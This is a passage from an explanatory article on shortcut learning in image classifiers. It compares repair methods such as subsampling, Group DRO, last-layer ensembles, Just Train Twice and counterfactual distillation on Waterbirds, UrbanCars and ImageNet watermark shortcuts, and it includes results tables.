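The simplest repair is to discard pictures from the larger groups until all groups are the same size, then train on the rest. For Waterbirds, this leaves only about 220 of nearly 4,800 pictures, yet Kirichenko and colleagues list a worst-group accuracy of 89.1% for a ResNet-50 trained this way.

Group-weighted training keeps all the pictures and changes the loss. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, while Group DRO aims to minimise

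$$\max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}\big[L \mid g\big]$$

where $L$ is the loss on a picture and $g$ is its group. In practice, it gives each group a weight that rises when the group's loss is high. A large network can defeat this by memorising the few exceptions, which brings their training loss close to zero without teaching it anything about birds. The method therefore needs strong weight decay or early stopping. It can also add $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of a group with $n_g$ pictures, where $C$ is a constant. For 55 pictures this addition is about eight times as large as for 3,500.

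In their survey, Ye, Jiang and colleagues report mixed results for balancing. In large networks, discarding majority pictures gave lower worst-group error than giving minority pictures more weight. Repeating minority pictures or increasing their weight in the loss can raise worst-group error late in training. Memorisation would explain both findings, since a network that has memorised 55 pictures learns little more from seeing them again.

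Augmentation changes the pictures, for example by swapping the background or repainting the surface. It needs no group labels, but someone has to know which kind of feature to alter. The wrong change can make results worse. When Izmailov and colleagues erased random blocks of Waterbirds pictures during training, refitting gave worse results, probably because a block is more likely to hide all of a small bird than all of its background.

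Broader pretraining improves the features before anyone considers a particular shortcut. It does not guarantee that the final layer will use them well.

### Suppressing one shortcut and exposing another

Waterbirds has one planted shortcut, but ordinary photographs may have many. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022; a different Li from the ImageNet-A study) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset with two. Each picture shows a city car or a country car on a city or country background, with a companion object such as a fireplug or a cow. In the training pictures, the background and the companion each match the car 95% of the time, independently of each other. Both therefore match in 90.25% of the pictures, only one in 9.5%, and neither in 0.25%.

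They also found a shortcut in ImageNet. Many training pictures of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, but none of the carton pictures in the test set do. When the researchers put a transparent watermark on every test picture, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. The average probability it gave to "carton" rose by about 7.6 percentage points from almost nothing, and it classified a watermarked goldfish as a carton. Its accuracy on real cartons rose by 40 points.

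CLIP models lost only 3.6 to 4.9 points, but their accuracy on cartons still rose by 12 to 16 points when the watermark was present. Many carton pictures in LAION, a web collection used to train some of these models, also have watermarks. A very large vision transformer trained only on ImageNet lost 3.5 points, so more data is not the only reason for CLIP's smaller loss.

Li, Evtimov and colleagues found that many methods for suppressing one shortcut increased reliance on another, which they called a "Whac-A-Mole dilemma". Training on repainted pictures, for example, is meant to reduce the use of texture. When the watermark was present, a ResNet-50 trained this way gained 52 points of accuracy on cartons, compared with 40 for the ordinary network. But its overall accuracy fell by 17.3 points instead of 26.7, so it relied more on the watermark by the first measure and less by the second.

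*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) explains the effect with a linear model that adds up the contributions of the object and the shortcuts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the car contributes 1 to the score for the correct class, and the background and the companion each contribute 1.5 when they match and −1.5 when they don't. The table shows what happens if a repair removes only the companion's influence.

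| Picture | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Both match | 4 | 2.5 |
| Only the companion matches | 1 | −0.5 |
| Only the background matches | 1 | 2.5 |
| Neither matches | −2 | −0.5 |

Pictures in which only the companion matches go from right to wrong, although the weight on the background has not changed. The companion had been masking the background's effect. The lowest score still rises, from −2 to −0.5. This agrees with Alavi's result that worst-group accuracy in the model never falls as a repair covers more shortcuts, even if some groups get worse. A larger accuracy gap for one shortcut therefore does not prove that a network has started to weight it more heavily.

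Li, Evtimov and colleagues' own remedy, the last-layer ensemble, uses one kind of augmentation for each known shortcut, such as repainting pictures to address texture and adding watermarks to address the watermark shortcut. It trains a separate final layer for each kind of alteration and one for unaltered pictures, rather than a single classifier on all the altered pictures. Their conference slides (2023) show that another output predicts which alteration a picture has, and the method uses that prediction to combine the layers' outputs. On ImageNet, all the layers share one frozen set of features, unlike the ensembles of whole networks that needed more pixels to reach a given confidence.

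The researchers report that the ensemble reduces several shortcuts without strengthening others. It needs a list of the shortcuts, but not a label for each picture. They argue that some requirement like this is unavoidable, because no method can remove unknown shortcuts without assuming something about them.

### When nobody has labelled the shortcut

Some methods estimate which training images are exceptions. Just Train Twice trains one network, treats the images it misclassifies as likely exceptions, and gives them more weight when training a second network. In Kirichenko and colleagues' comparison, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.7% on Waterbirds, compared with 74.9% for ordinary training and 91.4% for Group DRO with full group labels. Like nearly all such methods, it still used group labels in the validation set to choose its settings.

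Delzer and Bender (2026) made the problem harder in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. Most of their datasets had 1,000 pictures, with only eight examples of each exceptional group for training and two for validation. They trained ResNet-18s from random weights, then tried to repair them with refitting, Group DRO, a penalty on the network's sensitivity to the shortcut's concept vector, and Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD).

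CFKD uses an image generator to alter each picture until the classifier's prediction changes. A teacher then judges whether the object itself has changed class. If only the shortcut has changed, CFKD adds the altered picture to the training set with its original label, which gives more examples to the groups that had few. The table shows worst-group accuracy when the other three methods had correct group labels. In the first four tasks, the shortcut matched the label in 98% of the training pictures.

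| Task (shortcut) | No repair | Refitted final layer | Group DRO | Concept-vector penalty | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% | 53.6% | 88.3% |
| Smiling (watermark) | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 32.6% | 51.2% |
| Blond hair (gender) | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% | 55.8% | 52.1% |
| Cancer in tissue (hospital's colour cast) | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% | 68.7% | 45.9% |
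| Stage of ovarian follicles (size) | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

Refitting did poorly in most of these tasks, but the procedure differed somewhat from Kirichenko and colleagues'. Delzer and Bender had no pictures to set aside, so they adjusted the existing final layer on 32 pictures from the original training set. The network usually classified all 32 correctly, so the loss was too small to change the weights much. In the follicle task, with 93 pictures per group, refitting gave the best worst-group result.

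CFKD had the highest accuracy averaged over the groups in six of the nine tests. It needs no group labels, but it does need the teacher. In the experiments, the teacher was a network trained on balanced data, standing in for a human expert who would have to judge thousands of altered pictures. CFKD also failed on a second version of the tissue task, where worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%, and the researchers could not find out why. Bender is one of CFKD's developers, so a comparison by another group would be useful.

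Some repair methods need group labels. Delzer and Bender tried to infer these labels by grouping similar heatmaps, using the same program that had exposed the padding around aeroplanes. This worked well when the shortcut was background brightness. In four of the nine tests they could not get usable labels, and for blond hair the program often grouped the pictures by background colour instead of gender. Wrong labels could make a repair harmful. On the second version of the tissue task, Group DRO reached 75.6% with correct labels but only 38.6% with inferred ones, below the unrepaired network's 42.1%.

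Alavi found a similar weakness in automatic editing, where one program proposes changes to a picture and another checks that the label still applies. In the linear model with noiseless training data, if the checker accepts even one edit that alters the object, the classifier can learn to ignore the object altogether.

A repair that works is hard to recognise without labelled exceptions. If a group has only two validation pictures, the measured accuracy for that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a search through many settings will easily find one that gets both right by luck. In the follicle task with inferred labels, choosing the version of the concept-vector penalty with the best validation score worked about as well as choosing one at random.
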